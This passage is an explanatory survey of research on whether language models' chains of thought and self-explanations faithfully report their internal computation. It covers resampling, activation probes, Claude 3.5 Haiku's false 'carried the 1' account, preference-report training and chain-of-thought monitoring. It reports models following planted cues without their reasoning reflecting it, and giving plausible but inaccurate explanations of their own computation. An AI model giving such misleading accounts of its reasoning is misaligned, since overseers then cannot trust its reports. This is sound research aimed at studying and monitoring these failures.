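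Training the same four models on resampling data improved their scores unevenly. They reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, where a cautious estimate of the ceiling is about 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer, where the ceiling is 0.51 to 0.64. Wrong responses may simply be easier, since the consequential step is often the last one, where the model states its answer.

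It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 98 percent of the steps are idle. Suppose that a model writes a certain step with probability p, and that it reaches its answer with probability a if it writes the step and b if it writes something else. Before the step, its chance is pa + (1 − p)b, and afterwards it is a. The importance is therefore

a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b).

In the arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B almost always writes `B=5`, so p is close to 1 and the importance is close to 0, even though the answer depends on that line. Du and colleagues give a similar example with logical expressions, in which a necessary step changes nothing because the model was going to write it anyway. Their measure identifies the points where the outcome was still uncertain, so a reader who flags a necessary but predictable step scores lower despite having understood the argument.

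Du and colleagues also found that more of the smallest model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards when thinking mode was on (61 percent, up from 24). They take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But a model can be nearly certain to succeed and still need to write out every step, as in the arithmetic problems.

They also applied the measure to a planted cue. The smallest model, with thinking mode on, judged 100 stories whose authors most readers considered to be in the wrong. Adding a cue that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 percent. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. In most cases the cue had determined the answer before the reasoning started, even when the reasoning mentioned it. An evaluation that checks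 whether the reasoning mentions the cue would call such a chain faithful, although the deliberation around the mention did not affect the answer.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Resampling shows when an answer has become likely, but not whether it is already present in the activations. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct answer in the activations of nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of questions on mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each reasoning step, they applied the model's own output stage to its intermediate layers to get a probability for each possible next token. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's probability was above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text so far.

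Suppose a chain has six steps, the internal reading passes the threshold after the second, and the answer appears in the text only in the sixth. The reading and the text then agree after the first step (neither has the answer) and after the sixth (both do), so the alignment is two out of six, or 33 percent. The average alignment across all models and question sets was 61.9 percent, but it depended mostly on the questions. Qwen2.5-32B had an alignment of 4.4 percent on ProsQA, a planning task, while some models exceeded 90 percent on other sets.

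The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0 percent of 168,302 detections, were steps where the internal reading hardly changed while the model kept writing. They interpret these as reasoning that continues after the answer has settled. To test this, they replaced the text of such steps, which changed accuracy by only −0.002, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. They also found that cutting the chain off at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. The replacement test is more convincing, since a random cut may come earlier and remove more of the useful reasoning.

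The measure is rough. It tracks the correct answer, which may differ from the model's own. If a model is going to give a wrong answer, the correct one may appear neither inside the network nor in the text, and every step will then count as aligned. A reading that hardly changes could also be staying low, which would mean the model has not settled on the correct answer. The replacement test suggests that many of these steps contribute little, but the 58 percent figure does not measure how much of a typical chain is unnecessary.

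Training a model to reason did not reliably improve the alignment. Three of the Qwen2.5 models have counterparts trained further on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This training raised the average alignment by about 6 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, lowered it by about 11 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, and made almost no difference in the smallest.

Alignment tended to be lowest where reasoning helped accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and question set). This would count against the idea that useful reasoning is also the most faithful, but the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation is weaker (−0.25) and not statistically significant.

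These findings are compatible with the arithmetic study. Kudo and colleagues prescribed a chain that ends as soon as it reaches the answer, so no text follows the answer. On ProsQA, a model may find the answer early and still write the full argument it was trained to produce.

### Conditions for treating a chain as evidence

These experiments suggest that, before using a chain as evidence of what the model computed, researchers should check that the task requires the written steps, that changing a step changes the answer accordingly, and that nobody could have read the answer from the activations before the model wrote the steps. A chain can meet any one of these conditions and still be a poor report.

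The usual check on whether a task requires the steps is to compare accuracy with and without them. This gives an average over many problems, but a user has only one chain of reasoning to judge. In the arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved about three quarters without any steps, and the average doesn't show which ones. A model may also need part of what it writes while the rest misdescribes how it reached its answer. For example, it might list the open brackets in a puzzle and say that it will close the most recent one, but then ignore that rule and use the list to find the most similar example and copy its ending.

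Altering a step tests whether the model can use it. This doesn't show that the step produced the original answer, because the model may already have had that answer, and the edit creates a conflict that wasn't there before. A model that follows the altered text may also just be copying the last number it sees, which was a possible reading of the multilingual experiments. Editing can also fail to reveal the influence of a planted hint. If "an expert favours option C" leads a model to write an argument for C, editing the argument may well change the answer, even though the chain omits the reason the model argued for C. Kudo and colleagues ask only whether the answer depends on the chain, and explicitly leave aside what the chain depends on.

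The condition about activations has problems in both directions. A probe may miss an answer that the network stores in a form the probe can't read or spreads over several places. The probes for the arithmetic problems were linear, so they are easy to interpret but can't detect more complicated encodings. Conversely, the half-readable value of B shows that information can be present without having much influence. Even if the answer is absent at the start, it may arise during the writing for reasons that don't appear in the text. For example, a model could recall what a substance does while describing the hydroxyl group in its molecule, and readers would wrongly attribute the answer to the description.

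Meeting all three conditions by accident is much harder, so meeting them would be good evidence that the model used the written steps to reach its answer, though not that the chain explains why the model took those steps. To test that, researchers also have to vary other possible influences, such as a hint, and see whether the reasoning reflects the change. Kudo and colleagues come closest to meeting all three conditions, in a very restricted format. Executing a program guarantees the condition about altered steps but not the one about activations, since some models printed an answer they had already found.

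A comparison of notations would have to test each condition in both symbols and words. Suppose that with words, the answer follows altered steps more often but is also readable earlier. The model may then be computing more of the answer in advance and switching to the answer the text supports when the two conflict.

### Useful without being a faithful record

A user can check an answer without knowing whether the written reasoning is faithful. If the chain multiplies 24 percent by 30 percent to get 7.2 percent, the user can verify the multiplication even if the model remembered the answer. Faithfulness matters when the user asks why the model answered as it did, or what it would do in a slightly different case.

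Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers should test faithfulness and monitorability separately. They call a behaviour monitorable if a specified monitor, human or automatic, can detect it in the model's output better than a baseline on new cases. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the text, so the same chain of thought can be useful to one monitor but not another.

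In one case study, a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option, and DeepSeek-14B sometimes switched to it. GPT-5.4 was given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and it correctly judged whether the model had switched in all 22 cases, half of which were switches. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73 percent of cases, but seven patching tests failed to find a place in the network where the hint took effect, so nobody knows whether those mentions reflect how the hint worked. GPT-5.4 succeeded even though the reasoning hadn't been shown to be faithful. But this doesn't show that the reasoning was useful, because checking whether the final answer was the hinted one or the correct one would have worked just as well.

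The other case study shows the reverse problem. DeepSeek-14B analysed programs for security flaws, and there was some evidence that its stated reasoning reflected its computation. A probe could detect from the model's activations whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability. Removing the direction the probe found changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, a suggestive difference (p = 0.051). Three GPT models, given the program and the reference answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They were right 42 percent of the time, below the 53 percent they would have scored by labelling every analysis correct.

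In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The explanation was coherent and the jury accepted it, but two human experts rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same character. A faithful record of the model's reasoning would have contained the same error, and the jury would presumably have missed it.

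Neither case shows an unfaithful chain helping a reader, although the judgments about the 100 stories come close. In those judgments, a mention of the cue could alert a reader to what had influenced the model, even if the surrounding reasoning contributed nothing. A direct test would compare monitors who see the chain with monitors who see only the final answer, on cases where the answer alone doesn't reveal the influence. It would also establish separately which chains were faithful.

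## Explaining an addition or a lookup that was never written down

A model that answers in a single forward pass leaves no written steps to check, so any account of how it reached the answer has to come afterwards. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 9.

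This arithmetic is correct, and most people learn it at school. But the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, also traced how the model arrived at 95 and found a different method.

### Two routes to 95

The school method has a fixed order. Someone has to add 6 and 9 first, because the tens column needs the carried 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead seems to work out two things in parallel:

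- *Roughly how large the sum is.* Parts of the network that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a part that stands for a sum near 92.
- *Exactly how it ends.* Other parts register that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. As in a memorized addition table, this combination leads to a sum that ends in 5.

Together these point to 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 (85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away). If the last digit is right, picking the nearest candidate gives the correct answer whenever

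|estimate − true sum| < 5.

This method needs no separate carry, because the estimate comes from the whole numbers and so already includes the ones digits. The real network is more complicated, because it adds up support for many possible answers.

| Claude's explanation | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|
| Added 6 and 9 to get 15 | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5" |
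| Carried the 1 | No such step |
| Added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | "Near 36" and "near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92" |

The explanation is therefore partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, although it seems to have retrieved only the last digit of their sum. The rest of the explanation describes a different method from the one the model used. If the model had written the same sentence before answering, the answer might have depended on the carried 1, much as later values depended on `B=5` in the problems with written steps.

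### How the researchers traced the routes

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and his co-authors therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name. To study addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature.

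They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and kept the connections that mattered most. The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing features in that model and observing its output.

In one test, the model predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. It gave 1995, which is 1959 plus 36, and the "6 plus 9" feature was active again. When the researchers replaced that feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. In the original sum, suppressing the features for the final 6 gave 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91. It isn't clear why the second result ended in 1, but the tens digit stayed at 9 both times, as expected if a separate route supplies it.

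The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original network exactly. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one position to another. The model could be doing some carrying that the substitute misses, so the evidence that the two routes exist is stronger than the evidence that nothing else contributed. According to an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the method, but this isn't direct evidence about the sum.

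The researchers confirmed that the same features produced 95 in the conversation where they asked for an explanation, but they didn't trace the explanation. They also gave only one transcript, which shows that a report of this kind can be false but can't provide a value for M or D.

### Why a textbook explanation can be wrong

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying, but it learns to do sums by strengthening whatever internal steps lead to the right number. Neither kind of learning makes the explanation match the steps. Ordinary language may add to the problem, since it has a familiar phrase for carrying the 1 but none for combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit.

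A textbook explanation can also be right. In another experiment, the model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that features for preeclampsia were active, although the word did not appear in the prompt. When they suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct problems it was also considering. So the diagnosis it gave as its reason had contributed to its answer.

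A model that always gave the textbook explanation, as in the invented bracket example, would be right about this patient but wrong about the sum.

### Digit by digit in other models

The same explanation might be more accurate for another model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which are openly available and write a three-digit number as a single token. They found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

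In one example, the model was given 347 + 231 = 578 to solve. The researchers replaced the activations of its neurons for the units digit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer became 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other two digits of the first. In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this produced exactly the intended answer for 51 percent of additions when they targeted the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 15 to 33.5 percent. The groups of neurons were also large, so the model does separate the digits, but far from perfectly.

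Those sums involved no carrying, which Baeumel and colleagues tested separately in Llama 3 8B. They started again from 347 + 231, which is 578, and inserted the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12. If those neurons also passed on the carried 1, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose most. Carrying in this model therefore seems to happen mostly outside the units neurons.

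"I added each column separately" would fairly describe how Llama 3 8B does sums without carrying, but it would describe Claude 3.5 Haiku poorly. "I carried the 1" might be true of Llama, which must account for the carry somehow. Part of the difference between the models may come from the methods, since one team traced features and the other swapped neurons.

Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, had no neurons for the units digit when it wrote the hundreds digit. It can compute the units digit in a later forward pass. A number written in words usually takes several tokens too, so the same could happen with words.

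### A lookup with an unstated rule

Researchers can also choose the rule themselves and train a model to follow it. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer without writing any steps, then asked them to explain their answers.

Suppose one table assigns 9 to α and 4 to β, and another assigns green to 5 and red to 13. The model gets both tables and the pair α, β, and has to name a colour. The correct answer is green, because the rule is to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the difference. The prompt never mentions subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. The tables change every time, so it can't memorize the colours.

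A true report would mention looking up 9 and 4, finding the difference, and looking up 5. Ryd and colleagues designed the task so that a model could hardly succeed without computing those intermediate values. But they didn't check the activations, and the model might find the difference in as roundabout a way as Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a sum. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether a model can state the rule than of whether it can describe how it computed the answer.

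The other three tasks were:

- *Sorting.* The model put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- *Hot Square Capture.* In this invented game, two pieces move one square at a time on a four-by-four board. A piece can capture the other only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. From b2 (2 + 2 = 4) it can capture a neighbour, but from b3 (2 + 3 = 5) it can't.
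- *Chess.* The model gave the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

The researchers asked the models to justify particular answers and, except in chess, to state the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, graded the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the models generally couldn't give a correct reason for what they did. In Hot Square Capture, for example, a model claimed that a move was valid if it landed on an empty space and the square between the two pieces was hot, which is not a rule of the game. The researchers make a partial exception only for sorting.

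A reader objected that the study covered only two small models that had not been trained to reason, and suspected that reasoning models would do much better. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only about half a year old, and the reader withdrew that part of the objection. Both models are still small, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The transcript from Claude 3.5 Haiku makes it less likely that only models this small have the problem, but it is weak evidence because it covers a single sum.

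### When a correct rule is only a guess

Both models could usually explain that they had sorted the numbers in increasing order. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the sorted list was in front of them when they gave their explanation, and increasing order is probably the first rule anyone would guess.

One explanation the researchers present as a mistake described sorting the items by string length and then alphabetically. For positive whole numbers, this gives the same result as sorting in increasing order. For example, 9 comes before 27 because it is shorter, and 27 comes before 81 because 2 comes before 8. The wording was confused, but the model may have sorted the numbers that way. A grader who knows the intended rule can't tell whether an equivalent rule describes the computation more faithfully.

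Hot Square Capture has the same ambiguity. Neighbouring squares always differ in whether they are hot, so "capture from a hot square" and "capture a piece that is not on a hot square" allow the same captures. The game also has only 480 positions, and 86 percent of them are draws with best play. A model might have memorized good moves. If so, a correct statement of the rules would not faithfully explain how it chose its moves.

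The most useful control came from a version of the lookup task in which the rule was to add the two numbers. After training, the model named the correct rule in a substantial share of its replies, but Ryd and his co-authors found that it had guessed addition about as often before training. In the notation used earlier, the rate after training estimates h, the probability of naming addition when the model uses it, and the rate before training roughly estimates f, the probability of naming addition when it doesn't. The two rates were similar, so D was close to 0 even though many of the reports were true.

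Subtraction is a better test because a model is less likely to guess it. An even better test would train one copy of a model to add and another to subtract, giving both the same instructions. Any difference in how often the two copies name addition would then have to come from what they learned.

### Training that damages explanations

Chess required the longest training, and this training damaged the models' explanations in general. The models tended to answer questions about chess with only moves, even though the researchers had mixed ordinary instructions into the training data to prevent this. Without those instructions, the ability to explain disappeared. A bad explanation of a move might therefore mean either that the model couldn't report its reasoning or that it could no longer say anything sensible about chess.

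The models had learned to write moves as pairs of squares, and Llama also began to use this notation in its explanations, calling pieces "the a1" or "c2" instead of knights and queens. It presumably still distinguished the pieces, since finding good moves requires it. This is a small sign that training on a notation can affect how a model describes its choices.

The models had learned the simpler tasks narrowly too. After learning to sort lists, for instance, they did noticeably worse at inserting a new number into an already sorted list. Ryd and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow learning might have made the models' computation harder to put into words. Researchers could test for general damage by giving a trained model the rules of the game and asking it to explain someone else's move. If it managed that but still misexplained its own moves, general damage would be a less likely cause.

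### Reasoning in words without learning the rules

Perhaps the models failed because they had learned to play without using words. To test this, the researchers trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time letting them reason in ordinary language before each move and rewarding the right moves. Both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could correctly state the rules or explain its moves.

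Before this training, both models said they didn't know the rules. Afterwards, Llama gave false rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them. A grader who only checks for the correct rules would fail both answers, but only Llama's would give a user a false belief about the game.

The reward may explain part of this. Training rewarded a model for good moves, whatever the preceding text said about the rules, so it did not directly reward accurate text. The text could have helped the model choose a move without describing the game correctly, or it could have had no effect on the move. Editing the reasoning would help distinguish these possibilities.

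The models may also have followed the rule without storing it in a form that could influence what they said. Another reader suggested that a model can learn a rule either as a trait of the assistant it plays, which it can talk about, or as a pattern it simply completes. This might explain why models have done better at reporting how they learned to weigh the features of a house when estimating its price. If the reader is right, a model's failure to state the subtraction rule isn't evidence that it didn't use subtraction. Researchers could look for the difference between the two numbers in the model's activations, change it from 5 to 3, and check whether both the colour and the explanation change.

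Training the explanations directly is difficult because nobody has a reliable record of the model's reasoning to train on. Ryd and colleagues propose using a judge that checks whether the model's statements about the chessboard are true, then testing the model on unrelated tasks that require it to report its internal states. The tests are needed because the model might learn only to justify its moves with accurate facts.

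Readers of the study discussed a test that doesn't need a judge's opinion. The trained model writes down a general set of rules, and the rules pass if an untrained copy can use them successfully. Any equivalent rule would pass, but so would Claude's account of the sum, since anyone who carries the 1 will get 95.

### The same tasks in words

Neither study varied the notation of the input. Lindsey and colleagues did not compare reports on "36+59" with reports on "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", and Ryd and colleagues did not compare "α" with "alpha".

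Some evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku would add the numbers in much the same way if they were written as words. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in astronomical tables and in the reference to *Polymer*, and the model used many of the same middle-layer features for a text in English, French and Chinese. If the computation stayed the same and the model still described carrying, its report would be as wrong for words as for digits. But the features that process the input differ between languages, and nobody has traced how the model computes the sum when it is written in words.

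The lookup task would suit a direct comparison of symbols and words. Researchers could train two copies of one model with Greek letters and digits, one to add and the other to subtract, and train a second such pair with everything in words. They would train all four copies to the same accuracy, then ask each for its rule. For each notation, D would be the share of the adding copy's replies that name addition minus the share of the subtracting copy's replies that do.

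## Reports of preferences learned in training

Ryd and colleagues trained models to follow rules that the models mostly couldn't state afterwards. Models have done better at reporting preferences, and researchers can watch this ability appear during training while keeping the wording of the questions the same.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as between condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. Each character gave different weights to five attributes of the options, but the training examples showed only the options and the choice. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models so they could also examine the models' internal workings.

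### A choice between washing machines

One of the characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. Let pᵢ be his weight on attribute i, xᵢ a machine's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ the ends of its range. The machine's utility to him is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

summed over the five attributes, and he picks the machine with the higher utility. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so that dollars and decibels become comparable. The researchers draw the weights at random from −100 to 100. The weights, ranges and machines below are invented.

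| Attribute and range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40 to 80 decibels | 60 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Price, 300 to 1,300 dollars | −100 | 800 | 500 | −50 | −20 |
| Capacity, 5 to 15 kilograms | 40 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Water use, 30 to 80 litres | −20 | 40 | 50 | −4 | −8 |
| Warranty, 0 to 10 years | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Utility | | | | 13 | 4 |

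Samsa picks machine A, although B is quieter and cheaper, because he happens to like noise. If his weight on noise were −60, A would total −77 and B −26, and he would pick B. A model can't infer this taste from common sense, so it has to learn it from the examples.

### Two correlations

After training, the researchers give the model new pairs of machines and estimate the weights it actually uses. They look for the weights wᵢ that best predict its choices in the formula

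P(model picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢdᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the difference between A and B on attribute i, measured on the scale from 0 to 1. In a separate conversation, they show the model a pair of machines and ask how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. It must answer with five numbers and leave out the choice itself. It can't see its earlier choices, so it can't infer the weights from them.

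This gives three sets of weights for each character: the target weights, the weights behind the model's choices, and the weights it reports. Atkinson and colleagues compare them with two correlations:

- *Decision performance* is the correlation between the weights behind the choices and the target weights.
- *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices.

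The second measure doesn't use the target, so a model that learned the wrong weights and reported those would still count as faithful. It also behaves more like D than like M. Because the weights are random, a model that gave the same sensible-sounding report for every character would score about 0 on average.

### Good choices come before good reports

In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the weights behind the models' choices correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports correlated with their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. To check whether the models were just guessing, the researchers put the same questions to the original versions, which had not been trained on the characters' choices. The original versions' reports correlated with the trained models' choices at only 0.10 and −0.01.

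Atkinson and colleagues tracked decision performance and faithfulness while they trained Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 training steps, decision performance was already 0.82, but faithfulness was about 0.25. By step 3,000, they had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The training data contained only choices, so nobody had taught the model to report its weights, and the questions were identical at both steps. A model can therefore perform a task well before it can describe it accurately, and its descriptions can improve with little change in its performance.

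The figure of 0.83 shows what is possible rather than typical, because the researchers partly selected this run for its faithful reports. They tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness at step 2,000. With their standard settings, the same model only began to regain the moderate faithfulness it had before training.

Before training on random preferences, the model's reports were somewhat faithful, probably because it used common sense both to choose and to report. The training changed its choices, and its reports no longer matched them. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters also reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but the faithfulness of their reports did not recover.

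The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had clearly negative faithfulness. They tended to claim to like what their choices showed they disliked, and vice versa. A reader who flipped every sign would still learn something about the model's choices, which suggests that some information about the preferences reached the reports in a distorted form. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal.

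The delay may be specific to Qwen. In 15 training runs with two Gemma 4 models, either the two measures rose together or faithfulness stayed low. Strong faithfulness again appeared only in the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters.

### Storing the preference early enough

Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network. A forward pass runs through the layers in order, and the original model already turns what it knows into text at certain layers. If training stores Samsa's taste for noise after those layers, it can still affect the choice between A and B, but those layers can't use it to produce a report.

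Their first evidence comes from ablation. They had trained the model by adding small sets of new weights, called adapters, to each of its 64 layers while keeping the original weights fixed. They then removed the adapters one group of layers at a time. These removals affected the faithful model from step 3,000 five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one from step 1,000, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the start of the network. The faithful Gemma model also relied on early layers.

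A stronger test directly controls which layers are trained. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, its reports were unfaithful. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became markedly more faithful, and decision performance still reached at least 0.75. The improvement could have come from training fewer weights, so they also tried freezing the early layers instead. Faithfulness was then about zero or negative in every version. This is good evidence that the location of training matters, because the researchers chose it themselves and changed little else.

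The proposal would also explain a smaller result. Atkinson and colleagues retested the 32-billion-parameter model, which they had trained without reasoning, and let it write out reasoning before it answered. Faithfulness then stayed comparatively high throughout training and didn't collapse early. In a transformer, information that first appears in a late layer can reach an earlier layer only through the text, because each written token is fed back in at the first layer. Written reasoning might therefore carry a preference from a late layer to the earlier layers that need it. For example, the model could write out a few imagined choices for Samsa, find that he keeps picking the noisy machine, and report that he likes noise.

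Another possible explanation is that, early in training, a model that reasons in words relies on common sense both when it chooses and when it reports. Its choices and reports would then agree even if it had no access to the new preference. The result also comes from a single run. It is still the closest these experiments come to testing whether words help, though it concerns written reasoning steps rather than the wording of the input.

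### Comparing decisions and reports inside the network

If a faithful model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, the same parts of its adapters should matter for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of models. For each pair, they took a character the model had never seen and trained two small adapters on identical data, one on top of the model from step 1,000 and the other on top of the model from step 3,000. They kept only pairs in which both models scored at least 0.9 on choices, but the faithfulness of their reports was below 0.3 in one and above 0.9 in the other.

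They then switched each adapter on gradually and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. Doing this for decisions gives one list of scores, a, and doing it for reports gives another, b. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

If three parts scored 3, 1 and 0 for both decisions and reports, the similarity would be 1. If the report scores were 0, 1 and 3 instead, it would be 0.1.

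| Models | Layer that matters most for decisions | Layer that matters most for reports | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 38 | 38 | 0.34 |
| Unfaithful | 49 | 38 | 0.08 |

The proposal predicts this pattern. The reports depend most on layer 38 in both groups, but in the unfaithful models the decisions depend most on a layer 11 layers later. The 95 percent interval for the difference in similarity is 0.16 to 0.36. Ten pairs chosen at random, without the selection rules, gave a similar difference of 0.21.

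The scores for individual models overlap, however, so the method can distinguish the groups but can't establish whether a particular model is faithful. The 32 pairs are also not fully independent, because every faithful model was built on the checkpoint from step 3,000 and every unfaithful one on the checkpoint from step 1,000. Anything else that changed in those 2,000 steps could contribute to the difference. To avoid this problem, the researchers looked at 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which reported some characters' weights better than others. Similarity and faithfulness were only weakly correlated there (0.197, with an interval that barely excludes zero).

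A high similarity is also weak evidence about the content of a report, because a model that read the right stored weights but reversed every sign could presumably score as high as one that reported them correctly.

### A shared source is not yet introspection

Attribution scores only estimate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues added an intervention. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share. This shows that the faithful models' decisions and reports causally depend on many of the same weights.

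Samsa's stored taste for noise could influence the choice by one path and the reported number by another, so the two could share a source without the number describing the choice. The model is also asked to report how it weighted the attributes "while making your decision", although it never states a decision in that conversation. A correct answer may therefore describe a standing preference rather than anything that happened during a choice.

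Training could also turn a model into a correct confabulator, whose reports are accurate but don't depend on the preferences they describe. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe a model that is trained to take risks and also acquires a separate, fixed belief that it does. It would keep claiming to take risks even if it somehow stopped. The shared weights in the faithful models are evidence against the preference and the belief being stored entirely separately. Researchers could test this more directly by changing the internal value for noise from 60 to −60 and checking whether the choices and the reported weight both flip.

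Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models to take financial risks or to write insecure code. Adding one fixed vector to an untrained model's activations was enough to make it describe itself as the trained model did, in 100 percent of replies about risk and 87 percent of replies about code. But many of the questions asked for a single word, such as "risk" or "safety", so a vector that only made the word "risk" more likely would pass without any self-knowledge. Reporting five numerical weights for each of 100 characters is much harder to do that way.

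In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guessing from the input, but they also want evidence that a model represents its own states as states. In their software analogy, an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values. By this standard, the results show that the faithful Qwen models can use a stored preference in two ways, which an ordinary program could also do. That may be enough for a user who wants to know what the model will choose.

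### Training the explanations themselves

If models have the information but use it badly when they report, training on reports should help. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of good reports, then tested the models on the other half. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini. The examples contained no information about the characters in the test, so the models must already have had that information.

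Reports also improved for 100 characters on whom the models had no training at all, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is weaker evidence because the models chose for these characters using their ordinary assumptions about what such people like, and the training may have taught them to state those assumptions more clearly.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of a model to predict the results of experiments on it. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: B", and a copy was trained to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In another, a copy was trained to predict how patching activations would affect the output. The table gives the share of predictions that were entirely correct.

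| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Patching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of the hint questions, although the answer changed in about half of them. Llama's scores show how much an outsider can learn from the same training examples, so Qwen's advantage of 25 and 10 points over Llama is a better estimate of what Qwen gains from access to its own workings than its improvement over the untrained version.

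That access may depend on having similar activations. In a third task, models had to describe which inputs activate a given direction inside Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B, a close relative with similar activations, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while Qwen and a much larger Llama did worse on most measures.

Li and colleagues also kept the model under study fixed and trained only a copy of it. The copy changes as it learns to explain, so strictly speaking it describes the model as it was before this training, whereas a self-report would have to describe the model that writes it.

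### Explanations that follow later changes

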